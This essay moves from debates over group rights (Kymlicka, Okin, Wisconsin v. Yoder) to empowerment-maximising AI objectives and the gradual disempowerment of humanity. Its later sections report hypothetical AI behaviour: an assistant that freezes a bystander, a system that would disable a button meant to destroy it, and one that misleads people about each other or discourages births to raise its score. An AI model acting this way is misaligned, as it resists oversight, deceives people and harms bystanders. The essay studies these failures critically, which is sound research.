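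List and Pettit think that an organised group can make contracts, keep its promises and take the blame when it breaks them, so they count it as a kind of person. But they don't give it the same moral claims as a human being. They hold that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient creatures, so groups should have only the rights that benefit such individuals. Because organisations are often much more powerful than individuals, List and Pettit would give them fewer rights but hold them fully responsible for what they do.

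Rovane (2014) calls this combination unstable. She argues that rational unity always takes effort, whether within a human life or a group, so no one is an agent simply by being human. If people's moral standing came from their agency, List and Pettit would indeed struggle to explain why a well-run company has less moral standing than a muddled person.

They have a better reason in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, where Haksar (1998) suggests that only a being with a consciousness of its own can be an end in itself. Nobody may replace such a being with a merely potential one, even if doing so would bring about more good. Closing two chess clubs so that their members can found a better one need not wrong anyone, but killing a man to make room for a happier one would be a terrible wrong. So a group's ability to make and carry out decisions, which command empowerment measures, doesn't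 show that the group has moral claims of its own.

### Protecting a group without binding its members

A group may still need power of its own to protect its members. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) argues that a state can disempower a national minority without violating any member's individual rights. It can encourage settlers to move into the minority's homeland, redraw internal boundaries, or run schools and courts only in the majority's language.

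Suppose 6,000 members of a minority vote on which of two languages their region's schools will use. Voting together, they have 1 bit of control over the result. Then 8,000 settlers arrive and all vote for their own language. Each member of the minority still has a vote, free speech and every other civil right, but their combined control over the schools' language has fallen to zero.

Minorities therefore ask for measures such as reserved land, or a rule that newcomers must live in the region for some years before voting there. Kymlicka points out that majorities protect themselves in much the same way, by limiting immigration and requiring new citizens to learn their language. He thinks it hypocritical to call such measures collectivist only when minorities want them.

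In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of claim a group might make. External protections shield the group from the wider society's decisions, while internal restrictions limit its members' freedom to question or change its traditions. Kukathas (1997) explains in *Multiculturalism as Fairness* that Kymlicka wanted liberals to accept external protections that make relations between groups fairer, but to reject internal restrictions on members' basic liberties. For example, liberals could accept a residence requirement for settlers but not a ban on members changing their religion.

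*Group rights and shared interests* explains why this approach appeals to liberals. If group rights rest on individuals' interests and apply only against outsiders, they shouldn't conflict with members' rights. But a measure aimed at outsiders can also restrict members. A ban on selling land to outsiders keeps a rich neighbour from buying up the territory, but it also stops a member from selling to the highest bidder. The conflict is sharper when the members are children.

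### The Amish and the last two years of school

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three fathers had kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. Two were Old Order Amish and one belonged to a related church. Wisconsin required attendance until 16, and a county court had fined each father $5. The fathers argued that high school would expose their children to worldly values during the years when they should be learning Amish work and faith. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their communities.

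The Court ruled for the parents. The Amish accepted eight years of schooling and taught their children practical skills afterwards, so the judges saw little benefit in one or two more years of school. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the community would be badly prepared for life outside it. The Court called this "highly speculative", because the state hadn't shown that many left or that those who did became a burden on others.

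The exemption protected a small religious community from the state, but it could also be an internal restriction on a child who wanted to go to high school. The Court decided the case on the parents' religious freedom and left open what should happen if a child disagreed. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she said she had left school because of her own beliefs.

Justice Douglas agreed that her father should win, but dissented in the other two cases because nobody had asked the children. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and the child's future was at stake. He cited one Amish church that lost 30% of its members, and reports of losses as high as 50% elsewhere. These figures can support either side, because they suggest both that many young people could leave and that many would need an education for life outside.

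Counting options favours the school, at least in a simple example. Suppose a girl who finishes high school can choose Amish life or any of fifteen outside occupations, for a total of sixteen options, or 4 bits. If she leaves school early, she can choose only Amish life or one of three outside occupations, or 2 bits. Even if high schools destroyed the Amish community, girls like her would still have fifteen options, or 3.91 bits. But this treats a whole religious way of life as one occupation among sixteen, worth 0.09 bits. Her parents would reject that description, and they could do so without being value collectivists, by saying that the community gives most of its members' lives their meaning.

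The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, which adults should protect until the children can choose for themselves. No upbringing leaves every future open. A child raised to be a concert violinist, for example, has little time to become a gymnast. But some options are easier to keep open than others. Pennsylvania let Amish teenagers spend the week working at home, except for three hours at an Amish vocational school, where they studied English, mathematics, health and social studies. The fathers' lawyer had proposed a similar plan before the trial, but Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected it as inferior to ordinary schooling.

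### Whether members can leave

Kymlicka's distinction works best when a restriction is public, such as a law against changing one's religion. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin objected that families impose many of the most serious restrictions at home. A community might let women vote and speak freely but bring up its daughters to marry young and obey their husbands. It could still claim external protections because it has no formal internal restrictions. Okin added that the leaders who speak for a group are often older men, and wanted younger women to take part in any negotiations over group rights.

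Restrictions on women can be formal too. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to those of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children had grown up in the pueblo, challenged the rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal courts couldn't hear her claim, largely to protect the tribe's self-government, and her children were left without membership.

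Okin's objection doesn't show that a state should take over such decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who would withhold power from a group assume its members would do better under the state, and that some scholars doubt this. A tribe whose children the government once took away to boarding schools has good reason to doubt it too.

In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Chandran Kukathas argued that a liberal state should neither give cultural groups special rights nor force them to become liberal. In his view, groups may live by their own rules because their members are free to associate, but every member must have the right to leave, and there must be a wider society willing to take her in. He accepts that leaving may mean giving up a great deal, but thinks the choice can still be free.

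Suppose a young farmhand and a mother of five both want to leave a strict religious settlement. Both may legally leave, so each has 1 bit of control over whether to stay. But he could make a living outside in sixteen ways, while she has no money and only one job open to her. If we count the lives they could lead a year later, including staying, he has seventeen options, or 4.09 bits, and she has two, or 1 bit. These figures don't include what she would lose if leaving meant not seeing her children again. A legal right to leave, like an employee's right to resign, is not enough to give someone an exit option.

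Kukathas grants that children are involuntary members of their communities, and that some adults, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have learned to live by traditions that leave them ill-equipped for life elsewhere. A right to leave is therefore least useful to the people who most need it. It also gives them less influence while they stay. The elders may listen to a farmhand whose departure would leave the harvest unfinished, but a 12-year-old girl can't threaten to leave.

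Kymlicka's position is closer to Kukathas's in practice than in principle. Although he condemns internal restrictions, he would seldom let a state use force to end them, because national minorities have their own claims to self-government and imposed reforms often fail. He makes exceptions for gross abuses such as slavery and genocide. Kukathas asks what difference Kymlicka's liberal principles make if groups may otherwise treat their members more or less as they like. Kymlicka's partial answer is that minority self-government should include institutions to enforce members' basic rights. American tribes that distrust federal judges, for instance, might accept review by an international body.

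Kukathas also objects that groups and their boundaries change, which is a problem for any attempt to protect a group's power. The Pueblo peoples, who speak several mutually unintelligible languages, united only twice in 300 years, the second time in 1920 to defeat a bill that threatened their land. A law that gives power to a fixed group may tie its members to whichever leaders happened to represent them when it passed.

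### The largest group

Nobody can leave humanity, and it has no outsiders to guard against. Some philosophers nevertheless think we owe something to humanity as a whole. Hartney quotes Virginia Held, who believes we have obligations to humanity collectively to bring about its continued existence.

A value individualist can care about humanity's survival too, because future people will be individuals. But suppose everyone alive today freely chose to have no children. Humanity would end without anyone losing an option they already had. A value individualist who objects would have to appeal to the good lives that later generations would have led, or to what the last generation would lose if nobody carried on its work.

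Counting future people's options equally with those of living people can justify large losses now. Suppose a worldwide restriction would take 1 bit from each of 8 billion living people, and that if humanity survives, 10 trillion more people will each have 3 bits. If the restriction reduces the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is 30 billion bits, which exceeds the 8 billion lost. If it reduces the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected gain is 3 billion bits, and the restriction is not justified. The result depends on the reduction in risk and the size of the future population, and nobody can estimate either reliably.

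Haksar's principle would forbid killing living people to make way for better lives in the future, but it doesn't settle how much freedom the living should give up to keep a future possible.

It is also unclear what protecting humanity's options would mean. If everyone on Earth obeyed one dictator, humanity could have enormous command empowerment while everyone except the dictator had almost none. Survival is an even weaker standard, since humanity would survive even if only a few thousand people did.

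Human rights law is meant to limit what governments can do in the name of survival. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a state may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the right to life or the bans on torture and slavery. Even when the U.S. Supreme Court exempted the Amish, it distinguished their case from threats to public safety, citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which it had upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination.

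### Four rules for one quarantine

A fever breaks out in a district of 100 people in a city of 10,000. The city can quarantine the district for a month while sending in food and doctors, seal it off completely, or do nothing. Doctors save lives in the district but sometimes carry the fever out. Suppose a free person has 4 bits a month, a confined person has 1, and a dead person has none. Suppose also that all deaths occur at the start of the year.

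| Plan | Deaths in the district | Deaths elsewhere | Total empowerment over a year, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quarantine | 10 | 490 | 456,000 |
| Quarantine with food and doctors | 10 | 50 | 476,850 |
| Sealed district | 40 | 0 | 477,900 |

**Maximising the sum** means sealing the district, because that plan has the fewest deaths. Thirty more people would die there than if doctors had gone in, and the total doesn't show that the city abandoned them to save others. The sum also implicitly weighs liberty against lives. Over one year, preventing a death saves 48 bits, as much as 16 people lose in a month's confinement. Over ten years, it saves as much as 160 people lose, so choosing the longer horizon would by itself justify confining ten times as many people to save one life.

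**Protecting a minimum for each person** can rule out the sealed district. Some proposed AI objectives do something similar by giving great weight to a person's last remaining choice. Suppose the city may not deny anyone food or medical care, or choose a plan that exposes anyone to more than a 15% risk of death. The sealed district plan does both, and its residents face a 40% risk. The other two plans pass, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the quarantine, even though the quarantine prevents 440 deaths. If the minimum included the freedom to leave home, it would forbid every quarantine. If the fever put somebody above a 15% risk under every plan, the rule would forbid them all. A minimum also doesn't protect options above it, so a government could keep everyone confined for years as long as each person had food, a doctor and one small choice.

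If we **allow only restrictions that members would authorise and can reverse**, the result depends on whom we ask, and when. After the outbreak, the 9,900 people outside the district could vote to seal it. If every resident of the district had to consent, one refusal would prevent a quarantine. We could instead imagine people deciding before they know where they will live, a method that Kymlicka borrows from John Rawls to judge what majorities owe minorities. Each person would then face a 0.4% risk of death if the city seals the district and 0.6% if it sends in doctors. People who cared only about their overall risk would agree to seal it, while those most worried about ending up in the worst position would choose doctors. Young children and future people can't authorise anything, so somebody else has to guess what they would accept.

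Reversibility has limits as well. A quarantine that residents could end whenever they liked wouldn't contain the fever, but one that only outsiders could end would leave residents dependent on people who benefit from keeping them in. A fixed end date and an independent court would reduce that danger, but neither could bring back people who had died for lack of a doctor.

If the district is a self-governing Indigenous community, it is also unclear which members should decide. Da Silva and Weinstock discuss whether such groups may control health policy even against individual rights, or only once everyone has a guaranteed minimum. Closing the community's roads to visitors would be an external protection, while a decision by its leaders to stop a sick member from going to an outside hospital would be an internal restriction.

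**Giving survival of the whole priority** does not help the city choose a plan in the case as described, because the city survives under all of them. But suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a doctor will carry a strain out of the district that kills everyone on Earth. If survival takes absolute priority, the city must seal the district even if all 100 residents are certain to die. The next outbreak, or any other tiny risk of extinction, would justify the same treatment, so the emergency could continue indefinitely. Extinction is indeed the one loss nobody could ever reverse. That is a reason to give a serious risk of it great weight, but not to let every remote possibility override everything else.

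The quarantine with food and doctors is the easiest plan to defend to the people it confines. Before any outbreak, a city could pass a law that guarantees food and care, sets an end date, and lets residents challenge their confinement in court. Within those limits, the city could choose the plan that leaves people with the most options overall. The confined residents would still give up a month of freedom mainly for others' benefit, since their own risk of death is 10% with or without the quarantine. The other 9,900 people therefore owe them at least a month's wages as well as food and doctors.

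## AI objectives that count individuals, and what adding groups would change

Officials deciding on a quarantine can weigh several rules against each other, but an AI system that maximises a number needs a single formula, and whoever writes it has to decide beforehand whose options count. Many of the formulas researchers have tried count only one person's options. For example, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that a coding assistant trained to empower its user raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192%, compared with an assistant that had only learned from examples.

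But programmers seldom work alone. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant may break other developers' work if it changes shared infrastructure to suit one developer.

### An assistant and a bystander

Yang and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, score a point and get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block their way, and only the assistant can move them. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its training neither rewards nor penalises it for what happens to the bystander.

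After training, Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead. They counted him as disempowered if it was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained the assistant in two ways.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant trained to help with the user's goal |
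|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of training mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to stop it. The assistant that estimated the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze him, because its estimate already assumed that he would move at random.

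Some of the lower figures are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues count any fall in empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised the bystander's empowerment as often as it lowered it would score about 50%. They also measure the fall against a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant never lets him out because the user's goals never appear there. He counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes free him by accident, even though he would also have stayed in the corner with no assistant. The harm is clearer in other cases. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

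An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the sum. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to fetch a key before they could score. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The summed objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, it led bystanders to score more points and users to score fewer.

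Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally but acknowledged that no weight is obviously correct. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take, which may be unrealistic.

### Control that serves no goal

Maximising empowerment can go wrong even with only one person to help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can give him one of two control panels. The first has seven switches unrelated to any of his possible goals. At each step he can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets him reach any one of the four goals at any step, or none, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

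An assistant that maximised his empowerment would give him the seven switches, although he couldn't reach any of his goals with them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe another failure in a measure they call goal revelation, the amount of information an observer could gain about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a lift has two buttons and takes passengers to the floor they choose nine times in ten, but otherwise gets stuck. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires behind the buttons, an observer who knows about the swap can work out where passengers wanted to go as often as before. Goal revelation therefore stays at 0.9 bits, even though passengers who trust the labels now never reach the floor they want.

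Conversely, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably attain many goals, no two of which can be satisfied together, then goal revelation and empowerment are both high. They also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations. The measures ranked situations in broadly similar orders, but empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best situation only 58% of the time. These environments contained no useless switches or swapped wires, so agreement could be much lower in practice.

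### From goals to a person's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from goals instead. Its AI system takes a list of goals a person might have and estimates how likely he would be to reach each one if he tried, without trying to find out what he actually wants. Heitzig and Potham call this his capability for that goal, C. It is 1 if the goal is already attained, and it shrinks by a constant factor for each step of delay.

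His goal-attainment power is then

I = log2 Σ C^ζ

where the sum covers all his possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. If he can be sure of reaching any one of k goals, his power is log2 k bits, the same as his empowerment.

The two measures differ for the man in the hall with four doors if one door sticks half the time. His empowerment stays at 2 bits. If his possible goals are to get into each of the four rooms, and we ignore delay, his goal-attainment power falls from 2 bits to log2(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5²) = 1.70 bits.

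The estimates also allow for people's mistakes. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people often choose the wrong one when they have too many. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β (beta) measures how accurately a person chooses. Someone who picks the better of two options 88% of the time has a β of 2 and should get about six options.

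The main weakness is the list of goals. If the list has a separate entry for each of 1,024 wallpapers and one for a life-saving medicine, losing the medicine hardly affects a person's power. If "having wallpaper I like" is a single entry, the medicine counts as much as all the wallpapers together. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Nobody would then have to write a list, but each wallpaper would again count separately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system that maximised goal-attainment power could also manipulate the choice of list.

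### From one person to many

To combine people's power into one figure, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers every person, I is that person's goal-attainment power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. They derive it from a list of axioms, four of which matter most for groups.

Individualism requires P to depend only on how much power each individual has. Anonymity requires P to stay the same if individuals swap amounts of power. Under inequality aversion, moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Limited trade-off means that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

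Another axiom explains the shape of the formula. Heitzig and Potham require that the ranking of two situations stay the same if everybody's goals become harder to reach by the same factor, which would take the same number of bits from each person. Together with the more technical axioms, this requires a person's contribution to the total to grow faster and faster as they gain power, grow in proportion to it, or level off. Only a contribution that levels off fits inequality aversion or limited trade-off, so either one leads to the same formula.

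Suppose an assistant could raise a user's power from 3 bits to 5 by taking a bystander's only bit. That would raise their total power from 4 bits to 5, so an assistant maximising the total would do it. But with ξ = 1, it would lower P from −log2(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68 to −log2(1/32 + 1) = −0.04, so an assistant maximising P would not.

### How far the last choice is protected

Heitzig and Potham prove a general result of this kind, Corollary 4.1. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit, the power to choose between two goals. If

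k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

then no increase in the k others' power, however large, can make up for taking away that one person's last bit.

When ξ = 1, k is also 1, so two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the sum inside the logarithm. If one drops to zero, he alone contributes 1 and the other still contributes something, so the sum exceeds 1 and P is lower. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 for this reason in an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and compare the result to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

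But this protection holds only when just one other person gains. If two others gain, raising each of them from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 is enough to outweigh the loss. If a million others gain, about 1.4 millionths of a bit each is enough. An AI system using ξ = 1 could therefore take away one person's last remaining choice to give many others a tiny gain each.

A larger ξ gives more protection. With ξ = 3, the corollary covers gains to seven others. Covering gains to everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33. P would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power, and a small gain for that person would justify very large losses for everyone else, as long as they still had clearly more power than that person.

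Trades between people who have plenty of options are less extreme. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ = 1, taking one option from a person with a hundred can be offset by giving two to someone else with a hundred, or five to someone with two hundred.

### What such an AI system might do

Heitzig and Potham combine the present and future values of P into a long-term figure that discounts the distant future and gives extra weight to bad periods and bad luck. The AI system tends to choose actions that score well on this figure, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the formula may leave out something important about power.

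In the simple situations analysed, the AI would make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. For example, if a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and doesn't much mind waiting, it would ask once before acting. It would usually split money equally between two people.

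In most versions of one model, the system would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about each other if their false beliefs raised P, for instance by telling each worker in the warehouse that all the others keep the corridor clear, whether or not they do. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

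There is very little experimental evidence so far. In the earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked one person's way. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because only one person was present, the test couldn't show how the robot would trade one person's power against another's.

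Heitzig and Potham also say that they haven't investigated people's power over each other. Their formula reflects some of that power, because it calculates each person's capabilities by averaging over what everybody else might want. Suppose a citizen can reach any of four goals unless a ruler intervenes, and the ruler would block all four under one in ten of the goals the ruler might have. The citizen's power is then log2(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits instead of 2, even if the ruler never intervenes. This partly answers Schmidt's objection about the locked room, where each prisoner is less free because the others could lock him in. But the size of the reduction depends on the system's guess about what a ruler might want.

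Population size is another open problem. Every extra person adds a term to the sum, which lowers P unless that person is all-powerful. Ten people with 2 bits each have a P of −1.32, while eleven have −1.46, so an AI system maximising P would have a reason to discourage births. P would also rise with every death if the dead dropped out of the sum, so to prevent this they would have to stay in it with zero bits. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, and disputes over who counts as human, but leave both for later work. They call for independent researchers to search for failures in the whole approach.

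### Scoring the ten members

The individualism axiom excludes a group's own power. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of defining any group's collective power by how well it could attain collective goals, and letting P depend on the power of groups as well as persons. They don't develop the idea. Their earlier paper mentions groups only as a possible way to make the calculations manageable.

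The example of the captain and his ten members can show what adding groups would change. Each member has 2 bits of empowerment if he is free to refuse and none if he is compelled. The group has 0.70 bits of command empowerment if its members are free and comply 90% of the time, and 2 bits if they are compelled. The table uses these values as a stand-in for goal-attainment power, with ξ = 1.

| What P includes | Members free to refuse | Members compelled |
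|---|---|---|
| The ten members | −1.32 | −3.32 |
| The ten members, and the group as one more term | −1.64 | −3.36 |

Compulsion lowers P by 2 bits when only the members count. Adding the group as though it were an eleventh person narrows the difference to 1.72 bits but doesn't change which arrangement scores higher. If w is the number of persons the group counts for, compulsion scores higher only when

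10 + 0.25w < 2.5 + 0.62w

so the group would have to count for about 20 persons, or twice as much as all its members together. With a larger ξ it would have to count for even more.

This result depends heavily on using command empowerment as a stand-in for goal-attainment power. The substitution doesn't change the members' scores, as long as their possible goals are the four things each of them can do. It changes the group's score a lot, because command empowerment penalises failure less heavily. If the group's only possible goals are the four plans, each of which succeeds 35% of the time when members are free, its goal-attainment power in that case is log2(4 × 0.349²) = −1.04 bits. The group would then have to count for only about four persons for compulsion to score higher, or about nine if failing on purpose is also a possible goal.

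Counting the group could also give an AI system a reason to break it up. With free members, P is −1.64 when the group counts and −1.32 when it doesn't. If a group dropped out of the sum when it disbanded, the system could raise P by persuading the members to disband. It would have the same reason to break up any group, and the weaker the group, the stronger the reason. To prevent this, somebody would have to fix the list of groups in advance, but people form and leave groups all the time.

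### A thousand groups among ten people

If an objective counts every group, it soon has too many terms to manage. Ten people can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each person belongs to 511 of them. Thirty people can form more than a billion.

Whether counting groups favours a strong organisation or its dissenting members depends on which groups are included. If we score every person and every group by joint empowerment, P is about −3.06 when the ten members are free and −10.00 when they are compelled. Compulsion now scores far worse than before, because it also takes away everything that any two, three or four members could have done together.

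A shorter list might include only groups that can make decisions, such as firms, towns and clubs. But a firm could create twenty subsidiaries to be counted twenty times, while a persecuted minority with no recognised organisation might not be counted at all. Letting the government draw up the list would give control of it to the institution that many groups most need protection from.

Even a sensible list would count some control twice. In the ten-member example, the captain chooses the plan, so the group's command empowerment is also his own. If the sum includes both the group and the captain, as an eleventh person, it counts the same choice once for each. An AI system would then have twice the reason to increase a leader's control over his followers, and it might describe this as empowering the group.

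Someone must also decide what a group's goals are. As we have seen, adding deliberate failure to the list of goals roughly doubles the weight at which compulsion scores higher. For a religious community, the choice would be far more contentious. A school that prepares children for other lives lowers the community's power if its possible goals include keeping them in the faith, but may raise that power if the goals include letting members choose for themselves.

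### Gains that reach the members

A formula that counts only individuals still reflects some of what groups do, because a group that makes its members' goals easier to reach raises their own power. Suppose ten villagers beside a river can each reach two places, so each has 1 bit and P is −2.32. Together they build a bridge, after which each can reach eight places, or 3 bits, and P rises to −0.32. Although the villagers built the bridge as a group, P rises only because each of them can reach more places, as a value individualist would want.

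If one villager seized the bridge and let nobody else cross, P would be −2.21, hardly better than with no bridge. A separate term for the village could hide the difference between a shared bridge and a seized one, because the village as a whole can still get somebody across in both cases.

But measures of individual power can leave out what people would gain by deciding something together. Suppose it takes ten people to carry a piano upstairs, and each will lift only if he wants it there. If the AI system assumes that each of the others is equally likely to want it upstairs or down, one person's chance of getting it upstairs is 1 in 512. Each person's power is almost zero, although the ten could easily move the piano if they agreed to. A system with a better model of how people talk and make agreements would give a higher figure.

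Voting exposes a more serious problem. The nine fishermen who vote every morning on where to send their trawler each have a 64% chance of getting the fishing ground they want, if the other eight are equally likely to vote either way. With ζ = 2 and the two grounds as the only possible goals, each man's power is

log2(0.637² + 0.637²) = −0.30 bits

If an AI system took over the trawler and always sent it to the northern ground, each man would be certain to achieve one goal and have no chance of achieving the other. His power would be log2(1² + 0²) = 0 bits. P would therefore be higher without a vote (−3.17) than with one (−3.47), even though the fishermen would have lost all control over their boat.

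This happens because a ζ of 2 favours reliable outcomes so strongly that one certain result beats two fairly likely ones. The vote would score higher than a fixed result if ζ were below about 1.5, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow. But as more people vote, each voter's chance gets closer to 50%, so ζ would have to be closer to 1. Elections with millions of voters would nearly always score lower than a fixed result.

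Counting the fishermen as a group would help protect their vote. Together they have 1 bit of power over the trawler if they vote and none if the AI system decides. Even with ζ = 2, the vote would score higher if the group counted for slightly more than four persons. But a weight that large would also make compulsion score higher in the ten-member example, if the group's only goals are the captain's four plans, so the AI system would be directed to help the captain compel his members.

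## When states and companies depend less on people

An AI system could help a captain compel his ten members, or it could do their work so that he wouldn't need to compel anybody. Ten machines that always comply would give him as much command empowerment as ten compelled members, and the ten people could do as they liked that day. But none of them could still stop the plan by refusing to do his part.

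Armies, firms and states have had to worry about losing the people they rely on. Soldiers desert, employees resign, lenders refuse to lend, and starving farmers grow less grain. This has limited how badly a group can treat its members, at least over time. AI may weaken that limit without anyone intending it.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if it doesn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may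 matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

The next premise is that AI will weaken both kinds of influence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and freed people for more complex ones, but AI may do the complex ones too. A company that insists on human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't, and a state could likewise fall behind its rivals. People also have less reason to learn a skill if they expect machines to take it over, which speeds up their replacement.

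When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, wages and other payments for labour had made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending was about 70%. If machines do most of the work, people lose influence as workers, and then as customers because they have less to spend.

AI could make states depend less on people mainly in tax, force and law. Suppose a government gets £90 of every £100 of its revenue from people's work and £10 from AI companies. If half the population stops working in protest, it loses £45. If it instead got £10 from work and £90 from AI companies, the same protest would cost it £5. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore most citizens while paying the army and the elite to stay loyal. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines that replace them might not refuse. And if AI systems write and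 interpret the law, it may become too complicated for people to use on their own.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to each other, so a harmful belief could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues add that problems in one system can spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying. Some remedies only shift the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it could prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

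The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in where society is going. Suppose AI raises the number of ways someone could spend a free evening from 16 to 1,024, or from 4 bits to 10. Over the same years, he could lose all influence over what his country does, and a measure that counted only his options for the evening would still show a large gain. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

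### Owners, strikers and loyal machines

Rob Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and objected that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to people and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that society should try to set up protections of this kind.

Ownership may be a weak protection, though. Many people own few shares or none. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends relies on the state to protect that income. Owners may also control little of what they own. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money.

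The example of kings also supports the other side, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that make matters worse but almost none that counteract them, as if people would do nothing. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and creative workers have already gone on strike over AI. The professionals whom AI displaces may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, so a single worldwide decline seems unlikely.

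Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance to help states stop protests before they grow. Strikes may also lose force, since a writers' strike hurts a studio much less once the studio can generate its own scripts. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while employers and governments still need people. If people resist and win lasting legal protections in that time, the later stages that the argument predicts may never happen.

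Other critics think that the problem mostly disappears if AI systems reliably do what their users want. People could ask their AI systems whether they were losing control and what to do about it. The remaining danger would come from AI systems that pursue goals of their own, or from a few people who use AI to seize power. But many AI systems will work for institutions. A ministry's AI could serve the ministry faithfully even if the ministers could no longer change its course. People also ignore good advice when following it would mean giving something up now.

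Part of this disagreement is about whose options count. If a few owners directed the world, humanity as a whole could have more command empowerment than ever while nearly every person had less influence.

### What people can bargain for

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to test the hope that people will do well as long as AI depends on them. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without it. To judge whether people do better, Mohseni compares life with AI to life before it.

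In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, people had all of it, which gave them a payoff of 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so a share x now gives them

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is greater than 1. If s is 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

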